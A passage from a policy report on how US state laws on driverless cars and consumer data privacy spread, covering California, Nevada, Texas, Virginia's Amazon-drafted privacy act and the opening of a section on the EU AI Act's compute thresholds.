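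The bill, SB 1298, caused two disputes. Carmakers objected that they would be liable if Google's equipment failed after someone fitted it to one of their cars. Trial lawyers wanted to keep the carmakers liable, and they won. The other dispute was about cars with no human present. Howard Posner, who analyzed the bill for an Assembly committee, argued that lawmakers shouldn't authorize such cars until the technology was ready. He was told that Padilla didn't want to remove the provision, "which in my mind meant Google was not willing to do that." Padilla replied that his office always had the final say.

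Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 1298 at Google's headquarters in September 2012. The act nominally settled the dispute over empty cars in Google's favor, but it also required extra oversight of them and told California's DMV to write the rules. The DMV allowed testing with a driver in 2014. Its December 2015 draft would have required a human driver in every car the public used. After manufacturers, disability advocates and others commented, the DMV dropped that requirement in a 2016 draft. Its rules for cars without drivers took effect on April 2, 2018, more than five years after SB 1298 left Posner's question about empty cars to the agency.

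### General Motors and the SAVE Act

Carmakers had organized by 2016, when Michigan passed the Safe Autonomous Vehicle (SAVE) Act. Lange, Licht and colleagues (2017) report in *The SAVe Act* that legislators had introduced similar bills in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Oregon and Tennessee by April 2017. They write that General Motors reportedly promoted the legislation, and cite a news report and a letter from the company to the federal car-safety regulator. They do not establish who wrote the model bill.

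Lange and colleagues were antitrust lawyers at the firm WilmerHale, and their paper is advocacy against the bill. It names no client, and a note describes the opinions as the authors' own. It does name companies that the bill could shut out, including Uber, Nvidia, Bosch and Microsoft. They objected to four kinds of clause:

- **Who may operate.** In most versions, only a "motor vehicle manufacturer" could test or run driverless cars, and the definition required a company to have made cars already.
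- **Distribution.** The Massachusetts and Tennessee bills also required the company to have "distributed" vehicles. If courts took that to mean selling through dealers, even some experienced manufacturers would fail the test.
- **Crash notification.** Cars needed an automatic system with particular features, which the lawyers thought resembled General Motors' OnStar.
- **Liability.** Carmakers had protection from lawsuits if someone modified a car without their consent. Companies that made only the driving system did not.

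The definition of a manufacturer is the strongest evidence of favoritism, because it would have placed no burden on General Motors and excluded its rivals whatever their safety record. The suspicion about OnStar is weaker. The charge that safety was only a pretext is also weaker, because a legislator could sincerely believe that a company with no experience building cars shouldn't put driverless ones on the road.

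Michigan's act broadened the definition to include companies that had built automated cars certified to federal safety standards, driven them at least a million miles on public roads with a test driver, and obtained $10 million of insurance. Google, which had been testing for years, was much closer to meeting those conditions than a newcomer. By April 2017, no other state had enacted a version of the model.

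Carmakers sought protection from liability for unauthorized modifications to their vehicles. They failed to get it in California in 2012 but got it in Michigan in 2016. Nevada's AB 69 of 2017 also extended this protection to developers of driving systems, which removed the imbalance that Lange and colleagues had complained about. None of the three states simply copied another, and each result suited the groups with influence there: trial lawyers in California, carmakers in Michigan, and technology companies in Nevada.

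### Uber, Arizona and the death in Tempe

In December 2016, California's DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars, which the company had put on San Francisco's streets without a testing permit. Uber moved its test cars to Arizona, which had no statute on driverless cars and required no testing permit. In an August 2015 executive order, Governor Doug Ducey had directed state agencies to take "any necessary steps to support" testing and operation, and had created an oversight committee in his office.

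On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days later. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates serious crashes, mainly blamed the driver, who had been looking at her phone. It also criticized Uber's safety practices and Arizona's lack of oversight.

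The law changed little after the crash. Less than three weeks earlier, Ducey had issued another order that let companies run cars with nobody inside if they certified that the cars would obey traffic laws. Arizona kept that approach and wrote it into statute in 2021. California's rules permitting cars without drivers took effect as planned, about two weeks after Herzberg's death. More states also passed laws. Stinnesbeck counted 21 states with driverless-car legislation in November 2017, and NCHRP counted 29 in June 2018.

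The fatal Uber crash in Arizona was the kind of accident Google had worried about in 2011. By the time it happened, many states had laws or executive orders welcoming driverless cars, and Arizona acted only against Uber. Early laws may have protected the industry from a harsher reaction, but the human driver's failure to watch the road also made it easier to blame Uber rather than the technology.

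### Two studies of how the laws spread

Smith counted three states with driverless-car laws in November 2012. MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* reports that 26 states allowed full deployment by April 2026. The idea of legislating spread, but that doesn't establish that other states copied Nevada's text.

*The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) examines the driverless-car laws that states passed from 2010 to 2023, using a National Conference of State Legislatures database. It sorts the laws into six subjects: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, operator requirements, testing, and the privacy of vehicle data. Eighteen states had authorized testing on public roads, but only five had rules on vehicle data: California, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada and Pennsylvania. Northeastern states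 were more cautious, while southern states such as Texas and Florida were more permissive. The paper concludes that the rules were badly fragmented, which raises costs for companies but also lets them seek out favorable states and then press others to follow.

The database evidence probably overstates how fragmented state laws on driverless cars are. The database's commercial category includes a Connecticut law that lets an official enter private property to restore rail service, and an Indiana law on fuel taxes. Differences between states on such subjects are weak evidence of how they differ on driverless cars. Still, the real contrast between California's permits and Arizona's executive orders is hard to reconcile with a single template.

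A Penn State study, *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024), examined why states adopted these laws. It combined interviews with a dyadic analysis, which examines states in pairs to see whether one follows the other. It found "substantial evidence for interstate learning", with help from intergovernmental organizations and the private sector. Laws can still be fragmented despite this learning, because a state can learn from its neighbor that it needs a law and then write a different one.

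The private sector's role makes the finding harder to interpret. Nevada's officials learned about driverless cars from rides Google arranged and a lawyer Google sent. A study can correctly count this as learning, but it was also lobbying. Learning and lobbying are easiest to tell apart when officials have a source of information independent of the companies.

Shared terms in driverless-car laws are weak evidence that one state copied another, because states take terms from the same outside sources. California's draft rules and Texas's 2025 law both define driverless cars by levels of automation from SAE International, an engineering body that publishes technical standards. Both also use the term "operational design domain", the conditions in which a car can drive itself, and California's draft took its definition from federal guidance.

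### California's rules after 2018

California's 2018 rules required separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. Companies testing cars had to report crashes, the miles they drove, and every disengagement, meaning each time the driving system failed or a person had to take over. For deployment, a company had to certify that its cars could obey the rules of the road. Once a company moved from testing to deployment and its cars carried the public, it no longer had to report crashes or disengagements to the state, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

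These rules did not drive the industry out. In federal data, companies reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona, 237 in Texas and fewer than 100 in every other state. These counts mostly reflect how much the cars drive in each state, so they indicate that California, which had the most demanding rules, also had the most activity. They can't be used to rank the states by safety. The fear of losing Google's jobs, which helped to pass SB 1298, now looks exaggerated, at least for a state where the companies already had their engineers.

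Another defect in the rules became obvious in 2023. The DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke them. That August, cars from Cruise, owned by General Motors, blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV did not want to shut Cruise down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. On October 2, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. After claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the dragging, the DMV took away the company's permits to run cars without drivers, and Cruise never got them back.

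The legislature responded in 2024 with AB 1777, which mostly concerned emergencies and traffic violations. The DMV incorporated that law into a much broader revision of its own rules, adopted on April 28, 2026 after almost two years of drafts and public comment. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makers of ordinary-sized cars must now test for 50,000 miles at each phase and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Crash reporting rules apply to deployed cars. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions without ending its permit.

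Some of the new duties follow directly from failures on the road. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, cars from Waymo, as Google's project is now called, made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds.

Other duties are weaker than they look. A police officer can issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no penalty, according to the California State Assembly paper. The officer leaves it in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may never learn of a notice the company fails to forward. The DMV also replaced its required disengagement reports with reports on system failures, hard braking and cars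 that get stuck in traffic.

In November 2026, the DMV used the kind of restriction it had lacked in 2023. Three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 on November 5, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department changed Waymo's permit on November 11 to bar driverless operation on freeways. A DMV spokesman told KQED that restrictions imposed after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, and the company can return to the freeways when it proves that it has fixed the fault.

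Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority. The company called the wider pause temporary and said it was evaluating its performance (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). This resembles Bradford's de facto effect, because Arizona, Florida and Texas benefited from California's order without copying its rules.

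### Texas gives its agency a limited power

Texas took the opposite course from California in 2017, when its legislature prohibited state agencies from regulating how driverless cars operate. In 2025, SB 2807 deleted that prohibition and let the state's DMV write rules and authorize commercial operators, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The bill's stated purpose was instead to let trucking firms install safety equipment without turning their independent contractors into employees. A Texas Legislature floor amendment at the bill's third reading contains the driverless-car text, so the main change came late, as it did with New York's RAISE Act.

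Companies have needed an authorization since May 28, 2026. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* describes what it involves, and the differences from California are large:

| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| To carry the public without a driver | Miles of testing in stages, and a safety case | The company's own statement that its cars meet six requirements |
| Agency's discretion | Reviews an application for each permit | Must approve any complete application |
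| Grounds for restricting a company | When necessary for public safety | Serious bodily injury has happened or is likely |
| Timing | Waymo's bar took effect within a week of the incidents | The company first gets time to correct the fault |

If a Texas company doesn't correct the fault in time, the department issues a decision, which takes effect on the eleventh day unless the company asks for a review. The company can then demand a hearing, and if it isn't held within 60 days, the company automatically gets its authorization back. Texas probably could not have barred Waymo from its freeways as quickly as California did. If Waymo had certified a fix in time, Texas might not have barred it at all.

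Texas's new law is still stronger than its old one. It requires an authorization and a plan for emergency crews, and Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced a public complaint process. Other states still require less. Alabama recently passed SB 226, which lets a company operate if it proves it has at least $100,000 of liability insurance, about the same as for an ordinary car. Dentons' *Guide to Autonomous Vehicles in the US* (2026), which describes that law, finds that the differences between states have widened as the industry has grown. Congress has not passed a comprehensive law that would remove them.

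### The first statute or the agency's power

Nevada's 2011 law was the first, and it helped California's bill to pass, but it had little influence on most of what followed. California, Michigan, Arizona and Texas took different approaches. The history of California and Texas suggests that whether the legislature let an agency rewrite the rules mattered more than which state acted first. California's DMV used the authority it received in 2012 to issue major rules in 2014, 2018 and 2026. Texas agencies could not regulate the operation of driverless cars for eight years, until the legislature changed the statute.

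Two states are a small sample, and they differ in other ways. California had more driverless cars, more incidents and a legislature more inclined to regulate, so it might have tightened its rules by statute if the DMV had lacked the power. Texas eventually changed course without a strong agency. The comparison is therefore good evidence that delegation made revision easier, but weaker evidence that revision depended on it. The delegation also came from California's first statute, SB 1298, which still mattered in 2026 because of the duties it gave the DMV in 2012.

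Delegation also makes it easier to loosen rules. California's 2018 regulations banned driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds, and labor groups supported bills to keep heavy trucks under human control. Governor Newsom vetoed one in 2023, saying the DMV already had enough authority, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The DMV then lifted its ban in the same 2026 package that gave it stronger enforcement powers. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* noted, while the rules were in draft, that the change came from the department rather than the legislature. An opponent of driverless trucks could reasonably say that delegation had taken the decision away from elected representatives.

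When a legislature leaves the detailed rules to an agency, companies can still influence them, but their early success may not last as long. Google's influence is more visible in Nevada's regulations than in its statute, and it came through meetings that attracted far less attention than a vote. Nevada's DMV had to rely on Google in 2011 because almost nobody else understood the cars. By 2026, California's DMV had years of crash reports and public complaints to draw on, and it could use them to revise its rules without asking the legislature for a new law.

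Texas has given its department much less discretion. The procedure in SB 2807 is almost the only way the department can suspend or restrict an authorized company. Officials will need another statute to act on a danger that falls short of serious injury, and the legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

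## State data privacy laws: California's statute and Virginia's rival

California passed the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in the United States in 2018, and no other state passed one until 2021. BSA's *2026 Models of State Privacy Legislation* (2026), a paper from a software trade group, counts 24 states with such laws as of November 2026 and finds that all but California's share one basic structure. That structure comes from a bill that failed repeatedly in Washington State. Virginia enacted a version of that bill in 2021, from a draft that an Amazon lobbyist supplied.

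A comprehensive privacy law covers personal data in most industries, whereas older American laws each cover one kind of data, such as medical records. A comprehensive law usually lets people see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them, and stop the company from selling it.

### The ballot measure behind California's law

In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real-estate developer, paid for a petition that gathered enough signatures to put a privacy law before California's voters. The legislature generally can't amend a law that voters have passed unless the law itself allows it, so legislators and companies both had reason to prefer an ordinary statute. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw his measure if the legislature passed a bill before a deadline in late June, and it passed one about a week after the text appeared. The resulting California Consumer Privacy Act has a much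 narrower private right of action than his measure, which would have let people sue over any violation. Under the act, they can sue only over certain data breaches.

Amazon had opposed the act. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021) draws on hundreds of internal Amazon documents and more than 70 interviews with lobbyists, advocates, policymakers and their staff. In a 2018 document, the company's policy team said it preferred no regulation but would otherwise seek amendments "to narrow any new requirements to the greatest extent possible." Amazon admitted in a later strategy paper that such laws "caught us by surprise."

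In 2020 Amazon began letting customers in every state request their data, although only California required it. California's law therefore changed company practice nationwide, another example of Bradford's de facto effect. It had much less effect on other states' statutes.

Companies struggling with California's rules asked other states for something easier. In late 2019 a lawyer for technology companies in California called Kirk Cullimore, a Utah state senator, to suggest a business-friendly law. The lawyer sent him some language for it, and Cullimore introduced a bill with that text. California's act was also awkward to copy. The legislature amended it within months, and in November 2020 voters approved a second Mactaggart measure that rewrote much of it and created an agency to enforce it. According to BSA, that agency must issue regulations on more than 20 topics, some of which other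 states cover in the statute itself. A small state that wanted California's law would have needed to pay for a similar agency or settle those topics without one.

By the time most legislatures were ready to act, trade groups could recommend Virginia's law as an alternative to California's. TechNet, which represents large technology companies, urged Vermont to learn from Virginia rather than California. In April 2021, a Florida Senate committee removed the private right of action from a bill that had begun as a copy of California's law, which left the bill close to Virginia's.

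### Washington's bill and Microsoft

The Washington Privacy Act first appeared in 2019. Its sponsors took much of its structure from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had taken effect the year before. *Laboratories of Capture*, a study by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the political reform group Issue One, describes how closely Microsoft worked on the bill. The company's president, Brad Smith, called legislators himself. Ryan Harkins, a senior policy director, annotated the final draft and crossed out sections he disliked. The state attorney general's office asked for a private right of action, but lawmakers left it out.

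Amazon also supported the Washington bill, but none of this evidence makes it a company-drafted bill.

The Washington Privacy Act died in 2019, and sponsors brought it back each year. In March 2021 the state Senate passed it 48–1, but it failed again after a House committee proposed adding a private right of action. Local privacy and consumer groups fought the bill every year, which may be why it could not pass even with the backing of two of the world's largest companies, both based in the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* calls the structure that most states now use the Washington Privacy Act framework.

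An earlier Washington state law is better evidence that language written by companies changed an outcome. In January 2015 Jeff Morris, who chaired a House technology committee, introduced a bill to give people more control over their voice recordings, fingerprints and face scans. Emails that Reuters obtained through public-records requests show that lobbyists for Amazon and other companies sent replacement language, which lawmakers often inserted word for word. After the bill passed in 2017, Amazon's policy team wrote that its changes meant the law would have "little, if any, direct impact on Amazon's practices."

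The record of how Virginia's law was written is unusually complete for a privacy law. It includes a stricter first draft, a final draft containing the companies' own wording, and Amazon's private opinion of the result. Amazon complained that Reuters had relied on "early, incomplete drafts of documents", but that doesn't account for the emails.

### Amazon's draft in Virginia

David Marsden, the state senator who sponsored Virginia's 2021 data privacy act, confirmed to Reuters that Amazon had drafted it. He said Meade Spotts, a lobbyist on contract to the company, gave him the text. The news site Protocol had first reported that Amazon wrote the bill, with input from Microsoft. Marsden also confirmed Amazon's authorship to Feathers and Ng, reporters at the technology news site The Markup. He had previously sponsored an Amazon-drafted bill on delivery robots, and he recalled that the company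 was "surprised how easy that went" and came back to him.

The Washington bill inspired Virginia's law, so Amazon did not invent the structure. Its lobbyist took a version of the existing text to a legislature that was likely to pass it. Amazon's political donations in Virginia had risen from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020, and the company was building its second headquarters there. The bill appeared in January 2021, met little opposition, and was law by March.

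When Marsden needed someone to answer technical questions, Amazon sent him to Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that Amazon described as a "neutral resource". Amazon had budgeted $100,000 for the Forum in 2018. Gray told Reuters that the Forum operates independently and that Amazon is one of more than 200 donors. Consumer advocates heard about the bill only shortly before it passed, according to Leonard Bennett, a Virginia lawyer who advises the National Consumer Law Center.

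Amazon called the premise of the Reuters article "flawed" and declined to comment on the drafting. The company said it had supported the act because the law gave businesses certainty and protected consumers' data. It also said that state officials, rather than private plaintiffs, should handle violations.

The effect of Amazon's authorship is harder to judge here than in the biometric case, because Virginia lawmakers had no stricter draft to abandon. Marsden told Feathers and Ng that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything." If he was right, Virginia would have had no privacy law in 2021 without Amazon's draft, which gave residents rights they lacked. Ibraheem Samirah, one of the few delegates who opposed the bill, thought the company was trying to head off stronger regulation. Both could be right. Virginia was also the second state to pass a comprehensive privacy law, and in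 the urn model, steering a copy matters most at that point.

### The two texts compared

The table compares California's act, as voters amended it in 2020, with Virginia's as it passed in 2021. Data minimization means collecting and using no more data than a purpose requires. A cure period is the time a company gets to correct a violation before officials can penalize it.

| | California | Virginia |
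|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | People can opt out of its sale or its use for targeted advertising, and one browser signal opts them out everywhere | People can opt out, but one company at a time |
| Sensitive data, such as health records | People can tell a company to limit its use | The company needs consent first |
| Data minimization | Necessary and proportionate to the purpose, judged partly by what consumers would expect | Adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary for whatever purpose the company has disclosed |
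| Definition of sale | An exchange for money or anything else of value | An exchange for money |
| Private right of action | For certain data breaches | None |
| Cure period | 30 days, until it expired in January 2023 | 30 days, with no expiry date |
| Enforcer | A dedicated agency and the attorney general | The attorney general |
| Employees' data | Included | Exempt |

California's law is stronger on most points, but Virginia's requires companies to get consent before using sensitive data, while California's lets them use it unless people object. Neither law requires companies to get consent before collecting ordinary data, a requirement many consumer advocates wanted.

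The definition of sale has large practical effects. Suppose a shop's website lets an analytics company record what visitors look at, and gets free reports in return. The shop has received something of value but no money, so it has sold data under California's law but not under Virginia's. California's attorney general settled a case of this kind with the retailer Sephora for $1.2 million in 2022.

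Most states took the structure of their privacy laws from Washington and Virginia but used California's broader definition of a sale. The Future of Privacy Forum describes an exchange for "monetary or other valuable consideration" as the common definition in state privacy laws. A study that traced each state's law to a single source would miss this combination.

Virginia also gave no agency rulemaking power over privacy like the power California's DMV has over driverless cars. Fazlioglu (2025) found in *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report 2025* that only California, Colorado and New Jersey had given an agency such power.

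### Evidence that the Virginia text spread

The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* examined bills, committee testimony and lobbying records in more than 20 states in 2021. Of the 20 proposed laws it classified, 14 followed Virginia's framework or something weaker. The classification depended on whether people had to opt out of tracking and whether they lacked a right to sue, and bills that mentioned neither also counted. The figure is a fair measure of how weak the proposals were but poor evidence of copying, because a legislator could leave out a right to sue without having read Virginia's law.

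The interviews are better evidence. In Connecticut, State Senator James Maroney said that a legislative lawyer "took the Virginia language and applied Connecticut terminology." Sponsors in Illinois and Kentucky said they hadn't consulted the industry at all, and that they and their staff had looked at other states' bills and arrived at a framework much like Virginia's. If their accounts are accurate, a company-drafted text can spread to places where no company is pushing it.

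A year later, Feathers and Ng reviewed testimony, public comments and lobbying records from all 31 states that had considered privacy bills since 2021. They counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for five large technology companies and two of their trade groups while the bills were under consideration. Seventy-five of the lobbyists had ties to a single California firm. The total is probably too low because several states lacked current records, but it also includes people who may have spent their time on other bills. Feathers and Ng thought it impossible to quantify how much the lobbying had shaped the laws. In testimony in Hawaii, however, the State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked lawmakers to kill a bill because it strayed too far from Virginia's law.

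Zeng and colleagues studied seven states: Washington, Virginia, Connecticut, Alaska, Utah, Montana and Maine. They compared lobbying disclosures from before and after each main bill and watched recordings of the hearings. Most of their spending figures cover everything a company lobbied on, so an increase doesn't prove that privacy was the reason. For example, Amazon's spending in Washington grew by 547 percent in 2019, but the company has many interests in its home state.

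Maine's records are more useful because lobbyists there must name the bills they work on. In its 2023–24 session, a bill with strict data minimization rules and a private right of action drew 256 lobbying reports, more than the state budget did. Lobbyists for Meta and for Charter Communications, a cable company, helped another legislator draft a rival bill modeled on Virginia's and Connecticut's laws. Neither bill passed, so Maine kept the status quo, which suited companies that opposed the strict bill.

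Color of Change's *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State ‘Privacy’ Laws*, hosted on the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) website, goes furthest, labeling 17 states' laws "industry-drafted" and giving only California and Maryland the opposite label. It appeared in 2025, when 19 states had privacy laws by Fazlioglu's count. The document relies on press reports and doesn't explain how it classified each state. It also praises Montana and Oregon for resisting the industry, though both must be among the 17 if Fazlioglu's count is complete. The evidence of company drafting is strong for Virginia and considerable for Utah, but for most of the other states, the evidence supports a claim of copying or lobbying.

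### The case for a shared text

Companies had reasonable arguments for the Virginia model. If state laws match, a business with customers in 20 states can use one privacy notice and one process for deletion requests. The cost of handling different laws weighs more on a small business than on Amazon. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the common framework should make compliance more predictable even as the number of laws grows. Marsden pointed out that "consumers had nothing" before his bill.

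The most contested provision is the right of individuals to sue. TechNet warned that the cost of litigation over honest mistakes "could be fatal to businesses of all sizes." The fear has some basis, since Illinois lets individuals sue under a 2008 law on biometric data, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. Consumer advocates can cite the same settlement as proof that private suits make large companies take a privacy law seriously, particularly in states where the attorney general has few staff.

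Montana is a test of whether companies mainly wanted uniform laws. In 2023 Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, drafted a bill on Connecticut's model, which by then was stronger than Virginia's. According to Zeng and colleagues, Andrew Kingman of the State Privacy and Security Coalition praised the draft at a hearing but privately urged Zolnikov to abandon that model. Three months later Kingman was advocating Connecticut's model in Maryland. Color of Change says lobbyists wanted Montana to use Utah's version, which was even weaker than Virginia's.

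Connecticut's text would have worked in both states if the industry had mainly wanted uniformity. Zolnikov concluded that it wanted "the lowest common denominator" in each one, and he kept most of his bill. This is only one episode, and a coalition's lobbyist has to satisfy members who disagree, but it suggests that the companies cared about how strict the laws were at least as much as whether they were consistent.

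### Why the counts differ

Published tallies of state privacy laws vary, mainly because some leave out Florida's law for its narrow scope. It applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that also meet a further condition, such as running a large app store. Fazlioglu's count of 19 excludes it. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont passed laws in 2026, bringing that count to 23, the figure in LaCasse's *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law*. Mayer Brown's *Vermont Enacts Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law* (2026) calls Vermont the 24th.

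BSA's *Models of State Privacy Legislation* (2026), a chart from May, listed 22 laws, including Florida's but not yet Louisiana's or Vermont's. It placed 21 of them in the shared structure and sorted those by strength. Nine states, including Connecticut and Maryland, had stronger protections than the baseline. Another nine, including Virginia, had baseline protections, and Iowa, Rhode Island and Utah had narrower ones. BSA represents software companies, which benefit if the shared structure looks like a settled consensus, but its chart shows that states with that structure differ a good deal in what they require.

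### Connecticut, Maryland and Vermont

Connecticut shows how far a state can move after copying another state's law. Bob Duff, the state Senate's majority leader, introduced a bill with a private right of action in 2020 and faced a hearing room full of lobbyists. It failed, as did his 2021 version. Maroney's bill passed in 2022. Maroney, who later led a multistate group of legislators working on AI, negotiated the final language with Kingman. Consumer Reports supported the bill only to head off something weaker.

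Connecticut's legislature then kept amending its privacy law. It added protections for children and for health data in 2023. In 2025 it tightened the wording on data minimization and gave people the right to question some automated decisions about them. According to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), further amendments banned the sale of precise location data from October 2026. None of these amendments lets individuals sue. Other states have copied them, so Connecticut's law has also become a template.

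Maryland departed further in 2024 with a law that lets a company collect only what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a product or service the customer has requested. Virginia's similar-sounding rule ties collection to the purposes the company has disclosed. For example, a recipe app might disclose in its privacy notice that it records what users read elsewhere online in order to sell advertising. In Virginia, the app could probably collect this data until users opt out, because the data is relevant to the disclosed purpose. In Maryland, the company would have to explain why it needs users' browsing history to provide recipes.

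Maryland also banned the sale of sensitive data, even with consent. It made these changes within the shared structure, and BSA counts it among the 21. A state can evidently keep the template's outline and replace its weakest duty. But Maryland also left out a private right to sue.

In 2024 Vermont's legislature tried to change both the duties and the enforcement, passing a bill with Maryland-style data minimization, a ban on selling sensitive data and a limited private right of action. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, objecting that private suits would make Vermont a national outlier. It was the first time any governor had vetoed a comprehensive privacy bill, and the legislature failed to override the veto.

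The law that he signed on June 16, 2026 is much closer to Connecticut's:

| | Vermont's vetoed bill, 2024 | Vermont's law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimization | What the requested product or service needs | What the company's disclosed purposes need |
| Sale of sensitive data | Banned | Allowed with consent |
| Private right of action | Limited | None |

Vermont's new law still goes beyond Virginia's. It applies to companies that handle the data of as few as 35,000 residents, and it lets people obtain a list of the third parties that bought their data. Its 60-day cure provision expires in June 2029. EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026) reports that EPIC and Consumer Reports had asked legislators to reject the bill and hold out for a stronger one.

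Scott's objection is the clearest sign of lock-in in this history. He treated being different from other states as a drawback in itself, and that drawback had grown with every state that left private suits out of its law. Kingman made the same argument in Maine, warning that the strict bill would "isolate Maine's economy" from a template covering nearly a quarter of Americans.

### The clauses that changed and the one that didn't

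Virginia-model states have often amended their laws. Fazlioglu found that no additional state passed a comprehensive law in 2025, but eight states amended theirs. No industry-written privacy bill passed anywhere that year, which Zeng and colleagues saw as a sign of resistance. That is weak evidence because no new comprehensive laws of any kind passed, and the amendments are more informative.

Many of the amendments restrict the sale of particular kinds of data. Oregon banned the sale of precise location data in 2025. Virginia's ban on such sales took effect in July 2026, five years after the state passed Amazon's draft. New Jersey banned companies of any size from selling sensitive data in June 2026, and New Hampshire has passed a ban on selling data about children under 13 that starts in January 2027, according to Valley News' *New Hampshire bans sale of children's data* (2026).

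Cure periods have also changed. Virginia's remains permanent, but California and all nine states in BSA's more protective group gave theirs an end date, and by December 2026 only Maryland's was still in effect.

Some states instead adopted weaker rules. Utah passed an amendment for car manufacturers in 2026, and Alabama's new law generally doesn't treat data transfers for analytics and some marketing services as sales. A state that passes a privacy law late doesn't necessarily copy the strongest existing one.

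Comprehensive state privacy laws have largely lacked a private right of action since 2018. California allows private suits only over data breaches, and no other state's comprehensive law goes even that far. Amazon's draft can't be the whole explanation, because bills with private suits were already failing before any state had copied Virginia. North Dakota's House rejected one by 75 votes to 19 in early 2021, and Duff's bill had died the year before. Washington's lawmakers had left private suits out in 2019. Companies opposed private suits everywhere from the start, and the template later let them also argue that a state allowing such suits would stand alone.

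Another Vermont privacy law suggests that the second argument matters. The day before Scott signed the comprehensive law, which does not allow private suits, he signed a genetic testing law that does, provided that the customer first gives the company notice and 30 days to correct the problem. The same governor and legislature accepted private suits where there was no 23-state pattern of excluding them. But genetic testing is a much smaller industry, so weaker lobbying could also explain the difference.

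Vermont's comprehensive law doesn't allow private suits, but legislators added a statement that they would consider allowing them if the attorney general doesn't receive enough money to enforce the law. The statement isn't binding, though a later legislature can check whether that condition has been met.

Massachusetts may settle the question sooner. WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the state House voted 146–0 for a bill that would let individuals sue only the largest holders of data. Only the attorney general could act against smaller holders, a limit that addresses the complaint that lawsuits would ruin small businesses. The Senate had already passed its own version 40–0. After the November elections, the two chambers still had not produced a final law, and ACLU of Massachusetts' *Voters rejected Big Tech's agenda. MA lawmakers should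 too* was asking supporters to write in favor of private suits.

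## The European Union's AI Act as a first mover

Washington State based the structure of a bill on the EU's privacy law, and most other states eventually followed that bill. European leaders hoped for the same influence over AI, as Meyer reported in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023). The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, more than a year before California enacted SB 53.

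### Rules for uses and rules for models

The Commission's draft regulated AI by use. It banned a few practices and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because its use is on a list that includes hiring, education and law enforcement. Companies that supply such systems must manage their risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

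Lawmakers later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their providers must generally keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. A stricter tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, can add a model below this threshold to the tier.

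A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

A model trained with about an eighth of the compute needed to reach the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York still falls into the EU's stricter tier, which starts at 10²⁵. As of May 2026, about fifteen models fell between the two thresholds and three exceeded the higher one, according to estimates that CSIS cites. In March 2024, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) believed that GPT-4 was the only model above 10²⁵. The EU's threshold has become much stricter in practice without being amended, because companies kept training larger models.

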